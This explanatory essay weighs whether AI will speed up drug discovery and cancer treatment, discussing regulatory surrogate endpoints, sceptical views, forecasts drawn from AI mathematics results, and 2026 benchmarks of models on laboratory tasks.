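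Surrogate endpoints could help with weaker drugs too. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures, and Teslo blames most of the delay on scattered data, poor incentives and an opaque regulatory process. Such delays also affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study she cites found 112 percent more private investment in blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogate endpoints, than in solid tumors, where they accept them about half the time.

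David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, doubts that today's general models know enough biology. In an interview quoted in Angelo's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026), he said they are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they learned from human language. He estimated that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery, and he expects more from many narrow models, each trained on data for one task. Even so, Lilly uses AlphaFold and agreed to its large deal with Insilico that same month.

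Transformer's objection would apply even to a superintelligent model. To learn whether a cancer treatment keeps people in remission for five years, researchers have to wait five years. AI might find a blood test that predicts the outcome earlier, but the data to develop and confirm that test would have to come from trials that run at today's pace. Old data is of limited help, because much of it sits in notebooks and on obsolete disks, and researchers often didn't record what a model would need. Robots could collect more, but they still struggle with tasks such as handling newborn mice.

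Regulators also have reason to be careful about accepting predictions instead of waiting for results. In *AI in Medicine* (2026), Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center recommends requiring a randomized human trial whenever nothing else can resolve the uncertainty. It also recommends testing any model used for approval against real patients' outcomes, rather than relying on its agreement with another model.

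Some obstacles are financial. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to prevent resistance, so a company may lose money on one even if AI designs it perfectly. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, takes this example from the physician Emilia Javorsky. Marcus expects AI's near-term contribution to come mainly from routine work such as paperwork and finding patients for trials. Halving the recruitment time in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, for example, would save 13 months, about as much as the low estimate of the time AI saved in discovering the drug.

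### What would prove each side wrong

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. In June 2026 he thought that was likely within a year or two if progress continued, so the period would end between about 2032 and 2038. Cancer death rates offer a fairly clear test of his prediction. They have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and at that pace they would be 18 percent lower after ten years. If AI compressed 50 to 100 years of that decline into ten, they would be 64 to 87 percent lower, and Amodei thought a reduction of 95 percent or more was possible. A fall of around 20 percent would mean he was badly wrong, unless excellent new treatments had arrived too late to affect the figures.

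Ricks's view would gain support if specialized models chose targets and molecules that succeeded in patients, but he would be wrong if general language models began to do so just as often.

Transformer's case would fail if a model trained on existing records could predict the results of long trials well enough for regulators to stop requiring them. People could start testing models' predictions now by having them predict the results of ongoing trials and publishing the predictions before the results are known. A cure for several common cancers within a few years would also refute Transformer's case. Approval of a single AI-designed drug would be very little evidence either way, because both sides expect some such drugs to be approved.

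### Mathematics as a preview

The mathematical results have changed some people's forecasts for AI in other fields. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

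Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that skill at proving theorems could carry over to other fields indirectly, through AI research. He doesn't claim that a model that can prove theorems can therefore design drugs, and he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he considers AI research similar to proving theorems because researchers can easily measure progress, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If AI automates that research, he expects the resulting models to be good at nearly everything.

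Some evidence supports both steps. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Companies first developed today's reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, but people now find them useful in many other fields.

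The argument is weaker for medicine than for software. The best human experts can't tell today whether rentosertib works, so even if Patel is right about 2030, an AI that equals them would have to wait for the same trial. It might be better at choosing the next drug, which would raise the success rate.

Patel also concedes that AI has made most of its mathematical progress on problems that someone had already stated. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions". Patel thinks this limitation hardly matters in AI research, where a small measured improvement is valuable even if nobody understands it. It probably matters more in drug discovery, where choosing a target means deciding which of many possible causes of a disease to investigate.

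The Leiden group objects to treating mathematical success as a measure of general reasoning, and notes that companies often train models on theorems assuming the skill will extend to other kinds of reasoning. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the model behind the October release could be a real step toward artificial general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and computer-generated training data with "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which.

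### The same models on laboratory tasks

Outsiders can't test OpenAI's internal models, but several groups tested the public ones between August and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which had formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, did much worse when it had to decide which experiment to run next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and gave the models only the records that existed at the time. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, and three other models met between 18 and 30 percent.

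The models interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. They mostly failed to work out how to use it, which is close to Ord's complaint about asking questions. But the low scores are partly due to the design. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed trivially and graded answers by what the laboratory had decided, so a different but equally sensible experiment could lose points.

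Models have done somewhat better at adapting existing instructions. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures and asked nine models to make suitable changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Adapting a procedure is routine work for a laboratory scientist, whereas few mathematicians could have proved any of the October theorems.

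The best of 14 models scored 0.545 out of 1 on the 1,078 chemistry tasks in *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The models often submitted chemically invalid answers even when all their software tools had run without an error. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean immediately rejects a comparable mistake. The model that ranked twelfth overall came first at choosing a series of experiments in light of earlier results, so a model that is good at chemistry tasks in general may not be good at this one. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2025 about AI agents working with a kind of microscope. Agents that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent at using the instrument.

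Real laboratory data is messy, which is part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because the charts and images in scientific papers tend to leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that scientists deal with every day.

Models are improving at laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study of beginners doing laboratory work and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. General models can also do well when they get quick feedback from the laboratory, as GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's automated laboratory. These results suggest that some of the skill carries over, but much less than one would expect from the mathematics alone.

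None of these tests shows whether a model can predict what an experiment will find, an ability that would save more time in medicine. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which OpenAI has begun using to test this. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they hadn't yet made public, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers, but 21 results is a very small sample. If each were a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would get at least 14 right about 9 percent of the time.
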